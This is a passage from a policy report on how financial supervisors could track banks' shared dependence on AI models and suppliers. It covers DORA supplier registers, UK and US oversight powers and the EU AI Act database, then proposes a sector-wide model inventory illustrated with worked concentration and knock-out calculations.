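The OCC tells its examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI causes losses through channels that banks already manage, such as bad loans, fraud and breaches of consumer law. A separate total might also count the same risk twice. Under this approach, however, an AI problem may appear as a credit finding at one bank and an operational finding at another, and someone would have to reread the files to see that both came from the same model.

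*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, Reuters, October 2026) reports that three leading US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks directly about their use of advanced models. The regulators wanted to know whether banks use technology developed in China, use AI agents to defend against cyber attacks, and can control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from serious disruption. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the exact questions are not public.

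The question about Chinese technology comes closest to what a sector-wide inventory would record, because it concerns where a model came from rather than how well a bank manages it. Several leading Chinese models are open-weight, so asking a bank may be the only way to find out whether it has downloaded one. If the regulators put the same question to every large bank and kept the answers together, they would have a small sector-wide inventory, limited to Chinese technology. That inventory could still be wrong, because a bank might truthfully answer that it had chosen no Chinese models while using a product that an American software company had built on one.

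Regulators can question banks directly within days of an incident, without waiting for an annual survey. But examiners may phrase the questions differently at each bank, and the answers may remain in separate files. Unless the regulators planned from the start to compare the answers, they would learn a lot about individual banks but much less about the banking system.

### Could the lists be added together?

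In their current form, the lists would give supervisors a reasonable picture of what firms use AI for, but a poor picture of which models they share. A supervisor who gathered every inventory in Singapore after October 2027 could probably count the firms that use AI for lending or fraud detection, see how many rated it as material, and draw up a rough list of direct suppliers. Even this would improve on a voluntary survey, because the guidelines apply to every institution.

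Counting shared models is harder because the lists don't use the same units or names. Suppose three banks run the same version of one developer's model. The first lists three use cases under the name of the software company that sold it the tools. The second lists a single model under the developer's name. The third has modified its copy and lists it as developed in-house. Together, the lists contain five entries that appear to come from three unrelated sources. No bank has reported anything false, but the supervisor can't see that the same fault would affect all three.

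Supervisors could easily remove some differences by telling firms to list models and use cases separately and to put the original developer's name beside any modified model. Versions are harder to track, because a supplier can update a model without telling the bank, so a list that was correct in January may be wrong by March. If a supplier hasn't told a bank which model its product runs on, the bank can't list that model, whatever format the supervisor requires.

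Combining lists across countries would add further gaps. An international bank might use one language model to summarise customer complaints in Singapore, London and New York. The model would belong on the bank's Singapore list and could well appear on its British one, but the April guidance gives the bank no reason to include it on the American one. A count based on the three lists would reflect differences in the rules as much as in what the bank uses.

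Even so, incomplete lists could shorten a search. The forty lenders' lists would not reveal the shared foundation model, but they would identify six software companies that the supervisor could ask instead of examining every lender. If the supervisor had no legal authority over those companies, it could have the lenders ask them as customers.

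## How far do existing supplier registers fill the gap?

Firm inventories are hard to combine because each firm chooses its own units and names. The European Union has addressed this problem for firms' contracts with technology providers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms record these contracts in a register with a common format and report it to their supervisors every year. The law is mainly about outages and cyber attacks, but its register is the closest working precedent for a sector-wide inventory of AI models.

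### What firms file

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the forms, which are fifteen linked tables together called the register of information. They apply to 21 kinds of firm, from banks and insurers to trading venues and crowdfunding platforms. Each firm lists every contract it has for technology services, including those with other companies in its group. A group can keep one register for all its members.

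Four codes connect the tables:

- Each contract has a reference number, which the firm makes up.
- Each company has an identifier. For a provider this is either a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code in use worldwide, or the EU's own equivalent. Providers based outside the EU need an LEI.
- Each function, meaning a part of the firm's business that the service supports, has a number such as F1.
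- Each service has one of 19 types, such as data analysis, software licensing or help-desk support.

Only the company identifiers and the service types mean the same thing at every firm. The code F1, for example, could mean card payments at one bank and sales at another. A supervisor can therefore fairly easily find every firm that buys from a given company, but has to read the firms' own descriptions to learn which of them use that company for the same task.

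The register also covers part of the supply chain. The company that signed the contract with the bank has rank 1, its subcontractor has rank 2, and so on. For each subcontractor, the bank enters the identifier of the company that receives its service, so a supervisor can rebuild the chain. But a bank generally has to list an outside subcontractor only if the service supports a critical or important function and a disruption at the subcontractor would impair the service's security or continuity.

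Firms decide for themselves which functions are critical or important. For each function, they report how many hours they could take to restore it and whether losing it would have a low, medium or high impact. The field-by-field instructions, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex I Instructions for completing the register of information* (2024), require more detail about services that support critical functions. Firms rate their reliance on each of these services and how hard the provider would be to replace, both on four-step scales, and report whether they have an exit plan and whether they have identified an alternative provider.

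These ratings cover both criticality and substitutability, which few of the AI surveys do. But they aren't fully comparable across firms, because each firm writes its own definitions of terms such as "medium" and "high" and files them in a separate table. Firms also don't have to name the alternative provider, so the registers may not show when many banks have chosen the same backup.

Firms send their registers to their national authority. DNB (2026), the Dutch central bank, set this year's deadline at 20 March, and CSSF (2026), the Luxembourg supervisor, gave most firms until 31 March. The national authorities pass the registers to the European supervisory authorities, three EU bodies that cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. An answer published by the EBA, the banking body, says firms must also tell their national authority in good time about planned contracts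 that support critical or important functions. Supervisors should hear about the most important new contracts between annual filings, but they may not hear when a software company changes the model inside its product, because the change may not require a new contract with the banks that use it.

### Errors in the filings

The European authorities analysed almost 1,000 registers in a trial run in 2024. Only 6.5% passed all 116 data-quality checks, but half of the rest failed fewer than five.

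Both firms and authorities had problems with the first compulsory filing, in early 2025. AFME's *DORA Register of Information* (2025), a position paper from a trade association for firms in Europe's wholesale markets, complains that authorities wanted different file formats, so firms active in several countries had to convert the same register repeatedly. National authorities also interpreted the common checks differently, and some rejected a file at the first error without reading the rest. Many errors were as small as a misplaced capital letter. AFME's members would like lighter reporting, but most of these complaints are about avoidable difficulties that should lessen as the forms become more stable.

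Company identifiers may be a more lasting problem. A bank must give an LEI for a supplier outside the EU, but the supplier has no general duty to get one. AFME reports long exchanges with suppliers over this and asks supervisors to treat a missing identifier as a flaw to fix later, not as a reason to reject the register. That seems reasonable for a single bank, but a supervisor counting how many banks share a supplier may miss entries without a valid identifier.

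Some firms still struggled to file their registers in 2026. About two weeks before its main deadline, the CSSF had received registers from only 40% of the firms required to file. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information*, the EBA also added a review of the data's content in April, after the usual technical checks, and firms could have to file again.

Such checks can catch missing codes and contradictory entries. They are much less likely to catch a subcontractor that a bank left out because it did not know about it, and foundation model developers are often several steps down the supply chain from the bank.

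### From registers to critical providers

The European authorities use the registers to decide which technology providers to oversee directly. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities collect the registers, assess with national supervisors how critical each provider is, and notify those they consider critical, which can object before the final decision.

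DORA sets four criteria for the assessment. The authorities consider how a large-scale failure of the provider would affect financial services, given the number and total assets of the firms that use it. They also consider how important those firms are to the financial system, how far critical or important functions rely on the provider, and how hard it would be to replace. Reliance through subcontractors counts as well as reliance through direct contracts, so a developer that had never signed a contract with a bank could qualify if enough banks had listed it in their registers.

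The authorities published their first list of designated providers, 19 in all, on 18 November 2025. *DORA* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, divides them into large cloud companies, data centre operators, network providers and companies that sell technology made for finance. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Dedicated AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic were still not on it in early December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

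At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that dedicated AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. Business Quarter also reports that the officials gave no timetable and announced no designations.

European finance may depend on the developers even though they are absent from the first list. The authorities worked from registers filed in early 2025, and the use of AI has grown since. Firms may also have used the models mostly for work they did not consider critical, and for such work they did not have to list a developer behind another company's product. Some developers also sell through the cloud companies, so a bank may have recorded only the cloud company. The European authorities already oversee some of the main routes by which models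 reach banks, because Google develops foundation models itself and all three of these cloud companies sell access to other developers' models.

Authorities can also use oversight to find out who depends on whom. The lead overseer, the European authority responsible for a given provider, can demand information, inspect the provider and make recommendations. It could ask a cloud company which developers' models its financial customers use, but it would need to ask the right question and might still not see how each bank uses the model. Its reach outside the EU is less certain. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that the list includes some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

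### Following one fraud-screening tool

Suppose a bank in Dublin buys fraud-screening software. The software sends details of suspicious payments to a foundation model through a cloud company's platform, and the model's output helps determine which payments to block. Four companies are involved: the bank, the software company, the cloud company and the model's developer.

The bank has to record its contract with the software company, which gets rank 1. It enters a function, such as "fraud prevention", and picks the closest of the 19 service types, none of which is AI. The bank might choose software as a service or security management, and the entry would look the same if the software used only hand-written rules.

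If the bank itself judges fraud screening to be critical or important, it should list the cloud company at rank 2, because the software would stop without that company. Otherwise, the entry can end with the software company.

The developer is harder to place. It also belongs at rank 2 if the software company has its own contract with it, but at rank 3 if the cloud company buys the service from it and resells it. The cloud company may instead run a licensed copy of the model on its own machines, and the software could then keep working for a while even if the developer closed down. In that case, the bank might reasonably decide that the developer is not a subcontractor whose disruption would impair the service. Two banks with identical software could therefore, in good faith, report different supply chains.

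| What a supervisor might want to know | What the bank has to enter |
|---|---|
| Who sold the software? | The software company's identifier |
| What does the bank use it for? | A function, in the bank's own words, and a service type |
| Does it use AI? | No field for this |
| Which cloud company does it run on? | The cloud company's identifier, if the function is critical or important |
| Who developed the model? | The developer's identifier, if the bank also considers it an essential subcontractor |
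| Which model and version does it use, and when did they last change? | No field for this |
| What data trained the model? | No field for this |
| How hard would replacement be? | A rating of the software company, if the function is critical or important |

A bank may add information to its register in any format, so a careful bank could record the model and its version. But supervisors could not count on finding the same details at other banks.

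The rating in the last row could mislead a supervisor, because the bank rates the company it has a contract with, not the model developer further along the chain. A bank could fairly rate its software company as easy to replace even if most rival products run on the same model.

Suppose that sixty banks use this software. Forty-five of them treat fraud screening as critical or important, and thirty of those name the developer. A search for the developer's identifier would find only those thirty, half of the banks that depend on it. But a supervisor with all sixty registers would notice that thirty customers of one software company name the same developer. It could reasonably suspect that the other thirty depend on that developer too, and ask the software company.

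The forty lenders from the beginning would be an easier case. Lending is central to their business, so they would probably treat loan scoring as critical, and the thirty-three that depend on one developer ought to list that developer if they know about it. The supervisor could then find them with a single search. It would know which lenders a faulty update might affect, but not which had received it.

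When Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June 2026, supervisors could have used the registers filed in March to identify some of its customers, but not to find out which of them used those models.

### British and American powers over suppliers

In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a company as a critical third party if its failure, or a disruption to its services, could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then make rules for the company's services to financial firms, restrict those services, demand information, commission an expert review and direct the company to act. Their rules for designated companies took effect in January 2025.

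One of these rules requires a designated company to map the people, technology and suppliers that its most important services depend on, which could be particularly useful for AI. Under DORA, the bank describes the supply chain, and it may know little about the suppliers furthest from it. A cloud company knows which developers' models it offers, so it could describe those links much more reliably. But it may know less about its customers' customers, because a bank that uses a model through a software company might not appear in the cloud company's records.

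None of this applies until the Treasury has designated a company. In January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated anyone and urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers. Business Quarter reports that the British regulators and the European authorities signed a memorandum the same month on cooperation over critical providers. The memorandum gives them a basis for coordinating oversight of a provider that matters in both places, but it does not create a joint register.

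In December 2024 the British regulators proposed that firms submit a structured register of their material arrangements with outside providers every year. Limiting the register to material contracts would make it shorter than DORA's and cheaper to keep, but it would leave out services that individual firms consider minor, even if hundreds of firms use them.

The American powers are much older. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets a federal banking agency examine services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them on its own premises. The law was written for work such as sorting cheques and posting interest, but it also covers "similar functions", and the agencies have long applied it to computing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon facility in Virginia in 2019.

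The American agencies don't have to designate a supplier before they examine it, so they could look at a small AI company that would never qualify as critical in Europe. But their powers cover only the services a company performs for banks, and a developer might argue that it serves the software company that supplies the bank, not the bank itself. The Act also does not cover services to insurers or investment funds, and the federal supervisor of credit unions has no comparable permanent power over their suppliers. If a bank, an insurer and a credit union all used the same model, the banking agencies' power to examine it would depend on the bank's use of it.

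The Act also contains the beginnings of a register. A bank has to notify its agency within thirty days of signing a service contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first, which is faster than an annual filing. But the bank only has to report that the relationship exists. It does not have to provide a ranked chain of subcontractors or rate how hard the supplier would be to replace.

Since 2022, companies that serve American banks have also had to warn affected banks about any computer incident that disrupts their services, or is likely to, for four hours or more. DORA requires firms to report major incidents to their supervisors. Such reports would help supervisors spot an outage that affects many firms, but they would be less useful in the case of the forty lenders, whose scoring tools kept running and gave wrong answers.

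### The AI Act's database

DORA's registers cover technology contracts without identifying AI. The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI passed in 2024, provides for an EU database specifically of AI systems, but only for uses that the law treats as high-risk. Two of those uses are financial: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The rule on credit scoring explicitly excludes fraud detection, so the Dublin bank's software would not need an entry on that ground. Trading algorithms are not on the high-risk list either.

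The Act requires a system's provider to register it, and defines the provider as whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A software company that sells a scoring tool to twenty banks would register the tool once. A bank that builds a scoring system for its own use is also a provider and would have to register it.

Public authorities that deploy a high-risk system must register their use of it, but private firms need not. The database would therefore show that the scoring tool exists and which EU countries it is available in, but would not identify the twenty banks that bought it. The provider must also describe the tool's purpose, the information it uses and, briefly, how it works. The Act does not require the provider to name the foundation model the tool is built on, although it could do so.

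Financial supervisors may learn more from another provision of the Act. Under the Act as passed in 2024, banks and insurers must assess how a high-risk scoring or pricing system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it, and notify the responsible authority of the results. For regulated financial firms, that authority is normally their financial supervisor. The supervisor would learn from the notices which firms use AI for these tasks and whom the decisions affect. The notices would be closer to a list of deployments than the public database would, but firms need not identify the underlying model in either.

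These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and insurance pricing (Morrison Foerster, *European Digital Compliance*, 2026). Until then, supervisors cannot rely on the database to list even all the scoring tools on the market.

Once both sources exist, supervisors could combine them. If the forty lenders were in the EU, the six software companies would each register their scoring tools in the AI database, and the supervisor could look up the same six companies in the DORA registers to find their customers. Some matches would be wrong, because a DORA entry identifies the company and the type of service but not the product. The search could also return a lender that had bought only a payroll program from one of the six.

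## How would a sector-wide inventory be built, and what would it compute?

Even after matching the DORA registers with the AI Act's database, a supervisor would have to guess which lenders use a scoring tool and which model the tool runs on. A sector-wide inventory would record both, and a supervisor could use its records to calculate most of the indicators that the FSB suggested in October 2025.

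### What to count

To measure how widely firms use AI, the FSB suggests an inventory of use cases across the sector. Authorities would break it down by financial activity (such as lending or insurance), by type of AI (such as generative or agentic) and by materiality, from critical operations to low-risk internal work. The FSB also suggests counting the critical services that rely on each provider, keeping registers of those services, and measuring the share of the sector's assets held by firms whose critical operations rely on AI from outside providers. To assess market correlations, authorities would count the users of each widely used pre-trained model and record its design, objective and training data.

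Most of these indicators are different ways of adding up the same rows. If each row describes one use case at one firm, a supervisor can count the firms that use a given model, or the critical use cases that rely on a given provider. The firms' assets are already in their financial returns.

The share of assets could mislead, because it counts all of a firm's assets if even one critical operation relies on outside AI. A bank with £500 billion of assets would add the full £500 billion to the total, even if AI supported only its £20 billion credit card business. The share would also be the same whether the firms all relied on one provider or each had its own. A supervisor would learn more by weighting each use case by the amount of business it supports, then splitting the total by provider and by model.

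### One row for each use case

A row needs about ten fields. The example entries describe a lender called C, which appears again below.

| Field | Example entry | What it helps a supervisor detect |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Lender C, with its company code | All three dangers, once linked to the firm's size |
| Use case | Scoring loan applications | Correlated failure: which firms could get the same task wrong |
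| Criticality | High | Supplier concentration that could do serious harm |
| Autonomy | Staff approve each decision | Herding: where models can act without a person |
| Application supplier | V2 | Supplier concentration |
| Underlying model and version | M1, version 3, since 4 May | Correlated failure, and concentration among developers |
| Host | The cloud company and its data centre | Outages that would stop several models at once |
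| Data sources | Credit records, 2015–2024 | Correlated failure and herding |
| Fallback | V5's tool | Supplier concentration: whether the firm has a substitute |
| Time to switch | 10 days | Supplier concentration: how long the harm would last |

Only the data-sources field would connect the twenty lenders that built their own default models on data from the same ten quiet years, because those lenders share no AI supplier. For herding, the inventory can show which models influence trades, but not the trades themselves.

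Many firms may already have much of this information. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from June, lists what a firm can document about each use case, including the underlying model, its origin (in-house, open-source or third-party), its materiality, its data sources, its dependencies on other models and suppliers, and any fine-tuning. Fallbacks and switching times are not on the list, although a separate practice covers business continuity. The practices are voluntary. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reports that the FSB released the final report in October, again with twelve practices.

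Firms keep these details in very different ways. In the draft, the FSB describes large international banks that keep central inventories in dedicated software, which may also trace the links between models. Some banks that use less AI rely on spreadsheets. A common format would therefore have to be simple enough to fill in by hand.

Some banks also reuse one AI agent for several tasks. They give the agent an identifier and record its permitted uses and known risks once, rather than for every use case. A sector-wide inventory could likewise record each product and model once, using three linked lists. Firms would list their use cases and the product behind each one. Vendors would list their products and the model, version and host each one relies on. For each model, a third list would give any earlier model it came from, its developer and the developer's country. The country matters because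 a government can cut off access, as the United States did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The FSB's 2025 indicators also include exposure to AI services in particular jurisdictions.

With linked lists, each fact comes from whoever knows it best. V2 would only have to state once, for all its customers, which model its tool uses. If the supervisor had no power to demand this, lenders could require it in their contracts.

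### Six lenders, five vendors, two models

Suppose six lenders make all the loans in a small country. Each considers loan scoring critical and buys its scoring tool from a vendor. The tools rely on two underlying models, both of which run on the same cloud company's machines.

| Lender | Share of lending | Vendor | Model | Fallback | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | V1 | M1 | Its own older scorecard, on its own computers | 1 day |
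| B | 25% | V4 | M2 | Its own older scorecard, on the same cloud | 1 day |
| C | 15% | V2 | M1 | V5's tool | 10 days |
| D | 12% | V2 | M1 | V3's tool | 5 days |
| E | 10% | V5 | M2 | V1's tool | 5 days |
| F | 8% | V3 | M1 | None | – |

This market looks fairly open from the vendors' names alone, but less so further down the supply chain. There are five vendors, and the largest accounts for 30% of lending, which is just lender A's share.

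| Layer | Largest single dependency | Concentration index | Pairs of lenders that share a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 30% of lending | 0.24 | 1 of 15 |
| Model | 65% of lending | 0.55 | 7 of 15 |
| Cloud | 100% of lending | 1 | 15 of 15 |

The concentration index is the sum of squared shares, the same measure Belgaid used for farms. For models it is 0.65² + 0.35², or about 0.55. This is also the probability that two pounds of lending, picked at random, depend on the same model. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index: 4.1 vendors, 1.8 models and one cloud company. Four lenders use M1, which makes six pairs that share a model, and two use M2, which makes one more.

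The same table shows how often a rejected borrower would get a fresh assessment from a different model. If lender A rejects a borrower, who then picks another lender with probability proportional to its size, the chance of being assessed by M1 again is 50%, because C, D and F, which also use M1, make half of the remaining loans. The chance of being assessed by the same vendor's product again, calculated from a list of vendors, would be zero.

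An index of 0.55 is not itself a measure of risk, since it shows how many lenders share a model but not how alike their failures would be. To combine the two, take the earlier variance formula and give each lender its real share of lending. If each tool fails with probability p, the variance of the share of lending affected is

p(1 − p) × [H₁ + r₁(H₂ − H₁) + r₂(1 − H₂)]

H₁ is the concentration index for lenders (0.21 here), and H₂ is the index for models (0.55). r₁ is the correlation between the failures of two lenders that share a model, and r₂ is the same correlation for two that don't.

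With p at 2% and the correlations used earlier, 0.3 and 0.2, the standard deviation is 8.8% of lending. It would be 6.4% if all failures were independent and 9.3% if every lender used M1. So if rival models fail together that often, keeping M2 in the market would lower the standard deviation by about half a percentage point. The reduction would be three times as large if r₂ were zero.

The inventory supplies H₁ and H₂, but the correlations r₁ and r₂ have to come from records of actual failures. In April 2025 the FSB published FIRE, a standard format for reporting operational and cyber incidents. The FSB suggests that authorities also use it for incidents involving AI. If those reports carried the same model codes as the inventory, a supervisor could begin to estimate the correlations. Serious failures are rare, so the estimates would probably take years.

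### Taking one model away

In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, urged firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). A knock-out test is a simple way to estimate the effects of such a disruption. The supervisor deletes one supplier or model from the records, finds every use case that relied on it, checks whether each firm's fallback would still work, and adds up the lending left without a working tool.

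If M1 becomes unavailable, lenders A, C, D and F, which account for 65% of lending, lose their scoring tools at the same time. A returns to its old scorecard within a day, and C switches to V5's tool, which runs on M2, after ten days. D has arranged to switch to V3's tool, but that also runs on M1, and F has no backup plan. D and F, which account for 20% of lending, therefore have no working tool until M1 returns.

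A supervisor relying on the lenders' own answers would see a much smaller problem, because only F, with 8% of lending, reported having no fallback. D honestly reported having one, since its main tool and its backup come from different companies and neither contract has to mention M1.

| What fails | Lending without a tool at first | After two days | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor V2 | 27% | 27% | 0% |
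| Model M1 | 65% | 35% | 20% |
| Model M2 | 35% | 10% | 0% |
| The cloud company | 100% | 70% | 70% |

D's backup plan would work if V2 went bankrupt, but not if M1 were withdrawn. Lender B could replace M2 with its old scorecard, but the scorecard wouldn't help if the cloud company failed, because it runs on the same cloud. Supervisors can't tell which failures a fallback covers by asking only whether a firm has one, as in the DORA register's question about whether the firm has identified an alternative provider.

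The supervisor can also estimate how long each firm would be disrupted. If M1 were unavailable for nineteen days, as Anthropic's two models were, A would lose one day, C ten days, and D and F all nineteen. Those lost days account for about 29% of the sector's lending over the period, though some of that lending would still happen, more slowly, if staff could assess applications themselves.

These figures assume that every fallback works as promised. When C moves to V5, the lending that depends on M2 rises from 35% to 50% of the market, so M2's developer would have to handle 43% more work at short notice. The supervisor could include developers' spare capacity in the test, but only the developers know how much they have.

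A knock-out test also covers only outages. Rohit Jain, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), has warned that a common dependency could cause disruption or errors at many institutions, according to *RBI fintech risks* (लारांश, 2026). When a tool gives wrong answers, nobody switches to the fallback, because the tool seems to be working. For an error in M1, the supervisor should start from the full 65% and narrow it down by version. If only A and F have moved to the faulty version, the error affects 38% of lending, and the supervisor knows to contact those two.

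### Is a fine-tuned model still the same model?

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a firm's own data. The FSB found that some firms report a fine-tuned model as a third-party model and others report it as their own.

In the six-lender market, this choice of words could greatly change the result. Suppose lender A has fine-tuned its copy of M1 and reports it as its own model. M1's reported share of lending falls from 65% to 35%, the concentration index for models falls from 0.55 to about 0.34, and the number of lender pairs that appear to share a model falls from seven to four, even though the market hasn't changed.

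Treating every fine-tuned copy as the original would be wrong in the other direction. A's extra training may have corrected exactly the weakness that C and D still have. Whether two copies count as one model depends on what the supervisor is worried about:

- If the developer withdraws M1, a fine-tuned copy that runs on the developer's or a cloud company's machines will probably go too. A copy that the lender downloaded and runs itself will keep working.
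- If the developer releases a faulty update, only the copies that take the update are affected.
- If M1's original training data left out recessions, every copy may have inherited the gap, except where a lender's own data filled it.

So it seems better to record which model each one was derived from than to settle on one definition. Each adapted model would have its own entry, giving the name and version of the model it came from and who can switch it off. The supervisor could then count the models derived from M1 together or separately, depending on the question, and the labels "third-party" and "in-house" would no longer affect the result.

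Some products use more than one model, so the models' shares can overlap. Suppose V1's tool reads an applicant's documents with M1 and then calculates a score with M2. Lender A needs both, so 65% of lending depends on M1 and 65% on M2. The shares now add up to 130%, and the sum of their squares (0.85) no longer has a clear meaning. The knock-out test still works, because it measures only what stops when a given model is missing. I therefore expect the test to be more useful than the index as products become more complicated.

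### Giving every model one name

The family tree works only if everyone uses the same names. Companies already have a common code, the Legal Entity Identifier, but it identifies V2 or M1's developer, not the model. One lender might use the developer's brand name, another a cloud reseller's name for the model, and a third a label such as "latest", which refers to a different version every few months. The identifiers that banks give their AI agents don't help, because each bank makes up its own.

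A usable code would combine the developer, the model and the version, and an adapted copy would carry its parent's code plus its own. For a closed model, the developer would have to issue the code, since nobody else can tell when the model has changed. For an open-weight model, software can compute a digital fingerprint from the published file, so two banks could confirm that they hold the same copy without asking the developer. But even slight fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, so the fingerprint can't replace a record of which model a copy was adapted from. The FSB encourages international standard-setters to work towards common classifications and indicators, and a code for models would fit into that work.

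Some lenders and vendors will not know which model they use, so the form should let them write "unknown". The supervisor can then report a range. If F could not name its model, M1's share of lending would be between 57% and 65%, which is precise enough for most purposes. If instead A could not name its model, the range would be 35% to 65%, and the supervisor would know which vendor to ask first.

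### Small firms

The FSB advises authorities to cover firms of different types and sizes and to keep the reporting burden proportionate to the risk. These aims conflict most at small firms. Leaving out lender F would barely change M1's share, which is 62% among the other five lenders. But suppose another country has ten large lenders with 80% of lending and 200 small ones with 20%, and 150 of the small ones buy the same product. If the small lenders are all about the same size, an inventory of only the large ones would miss a dependency that covers 15% of lending.

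Linked lists would make it easier to include small firms. A small lender would need to report only its use case, the product and its fallback, because the vendor's entry would supply the model, version and host. The median firm in Britain's 2024 survey had nine AI use cases, so the form would often fit on a page.

The supervisor could also survey a random sample. If it asked 50 of the 200 small lenders, its estimate of the proportion using a given product would usually be within about 12 percentage points of the truth. That would be enough to discover that most of them share a product, but not to identify all 150 that use it and warn them.

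Some authorities already include very small institutions in their rules on models. The RBI's guidance of 3 December 2026 covers institutions from foreign banks to rural co-operative banks, and applies to AI and third-party models, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*. The RBI said further AI-specific requirements may follow, but gave no timetable.

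### How quickly the records go out of date

The committee that advised the RBI in 2025 wanted firms to update their inventories every six months. That may be often enough for some fields in the inventory but not for others. A vendor contract may last for years, but the model inside the product can change several times in that period.

Suppose the model version behind a typical product changes twice a year, at random times. If firms report once a year, an entry will be correct about 43% of the time. Half-yearly reports raise this to 63%, and monthly reports to 92%. Monthly reporting would be a heavy burden for 200 small lenders, but much less so for a few vendors, who already know the date of each change.

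An out-of-date inventory can produce a nearly correct concentration index and still mislead a supervisor about who would be affected by a fault. Suppose V2 moves its product from M1 to M2. M1's share of lending drops to 38% and M2's rises to 62%, so the index falls only from 0.55 to 0.53. But a supervisor with the old records would expect a fault in M2 to affect only B and E, and would fail to warn C and D.

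Reports triggered by events could fill part of the gap. Under the RBI's new guidance, firms review each model's risk tier at least once a year, and sooner if specific triggers occur. For a sector-wide inventory, firms could similarly file a full report every year and a short notice whenever a critical use case has a change in its underlying model, its supplier or how far it can act alone.

### Pooling data without exposing firms

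Different authorities often supervise banks, insurers and investment firms, and the FSB encourages them to share more data. Firms have good reason to worry about this sharing, because a list of which bank runs which version of which model would interest competitors and would be even more useful to a hacker who had found a weakness in M1.

Authorities can do most of the calculations without exchanging firms' records. Suppose one authority supervises lenders A, B and C and another supervises D, E and F. The first reports that 45% of the country's lending depends on M1 and 25% on M2, and the second reports 20% and 10%. The authorities can add these to get 65% and 35%, then calculate the index exactly without naming a lender. They could also split the knock-out test. If both had the vendors' list of products and models, each could test its own lenders and share only the total left without a tool.

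The two authorities need to exchange totals for each model, under codes that mean the same thing to both. Their own concentration indices, 0.54 and 0.56, are not enough, because they would be the same if the second group of lenders used two models that the first group did not use. The index for the whole country would then be about 0.32 instead of 0.55.

The Indian proposal also has this difficulty. The committee's report (RBI, 2025) describes a repository of aggregate information, such as the types and number of AI models, high-risk use cases, critical dependencies and model failures. It suggests that the repository could help authorities monitor "model correlation and model herding". Totals of six scoring tools and two underlying models would not be enough for this, because they would be the same whether three or five lenders depended on M1. The repository would have to keep each dependency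 linked to the amount of business that relies on it.

The links don't require firms' names. Each firm could have a permanent code, and a small team could hold the key that matches codes to names and use it only to warn affected firms. This would preserve most of the anonymity the committee wanted and still let the RBI find the thirty lenders with a faulty model.

Codes offer less protection in a small market, where a firm's size can identify it. In the six-lender country, anyone who saw that a lender with 30% of the market depended on M1 would know that it was A. Published totals can also identify firms. If the authorities published M2's share as 35%, lender B could subtract its own 25% and work out that the rest belonged to a lender with 10%, which can only be E.

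## What would an inventory miss, and what could fill the gap?

Even a complete, up-to-date inventory would show only which models firms run, not how those models behave once firms have set them up, and this gap matters most for herding.

Suppose two funds use the same language model. One asks it each month which shares look cheap, and a committee decides what to buy. The other lets an agent read headlines all day and sell within seconds, with a strict limit on losses. When prices fall sharply, the agent sells, while the committee may well decide to buy. The inventory would show a shared dependency, although the funds' trades partly cancel out. Two other funds might use rival models and look unrelated in the inventory, but if they read the same news service, give their models similar instructions and have the same loss limit, they could easily sell at the same time.

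The experiments described earlier support both halves of this objection. Thirty copies of one model with identical instructions disagreed about whether to leave a fund, while rival models often make the same mistakes. A supervisor who used the inventory to measure herding would therefore sometimes see a risk where there is none and miss one that exists.

The objection is much weaker for outages. If a developer withdraws a model, every firm that depends on it loses it, whatever instructions the firm has written. For errors, the objection is stronger than for outages but weaker than for herding, because a firm's settings affect how much damage a faulty model does. For herding, the inventory mainly helps a supervisor decide where to look. Narrowing five hundred firms to the fifty whose systems have a lot in common is useful even if only some of those fifty would act alike.

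More detailed entries would help a little. The FSB suggests recording features such as a model's time horizon and objective, which would distinguish the monthly committee from the fast agent. But firms can change a model's instructions daily, and nobody can reliably predict from them what a language model will do in a market crash. At some point it becomes easier to watch what the systems do than to add more detail to the inventory.

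### What firms can't put on the list

Firms may not know about all the AI they use. The European Systemic Risk Board's July 2026 report, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, describes how hard it is for an institution to keep track of AI in customer interfaces, internal agents, business processes and links with outside companies. A supplier can add an AI feature to software that a firm has used for years, with no new contract to prompt the firm to update its inventory.

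Staff also use tools that their employers have not approved. A credit analyst who pastes an applicant's accounts into a public chatbot creates a dependency that appears in no inventory. The FSB treats leaks of sensitive data to outside AI tools as a type of cyber incident that authorities could count. But unapproved use can also make firms act alike, for example if analysts at thirty firms ask the same chatbot about the same company on the same morning. A firm can find some unapproved use in its network records, but not what staff do on their own phones.

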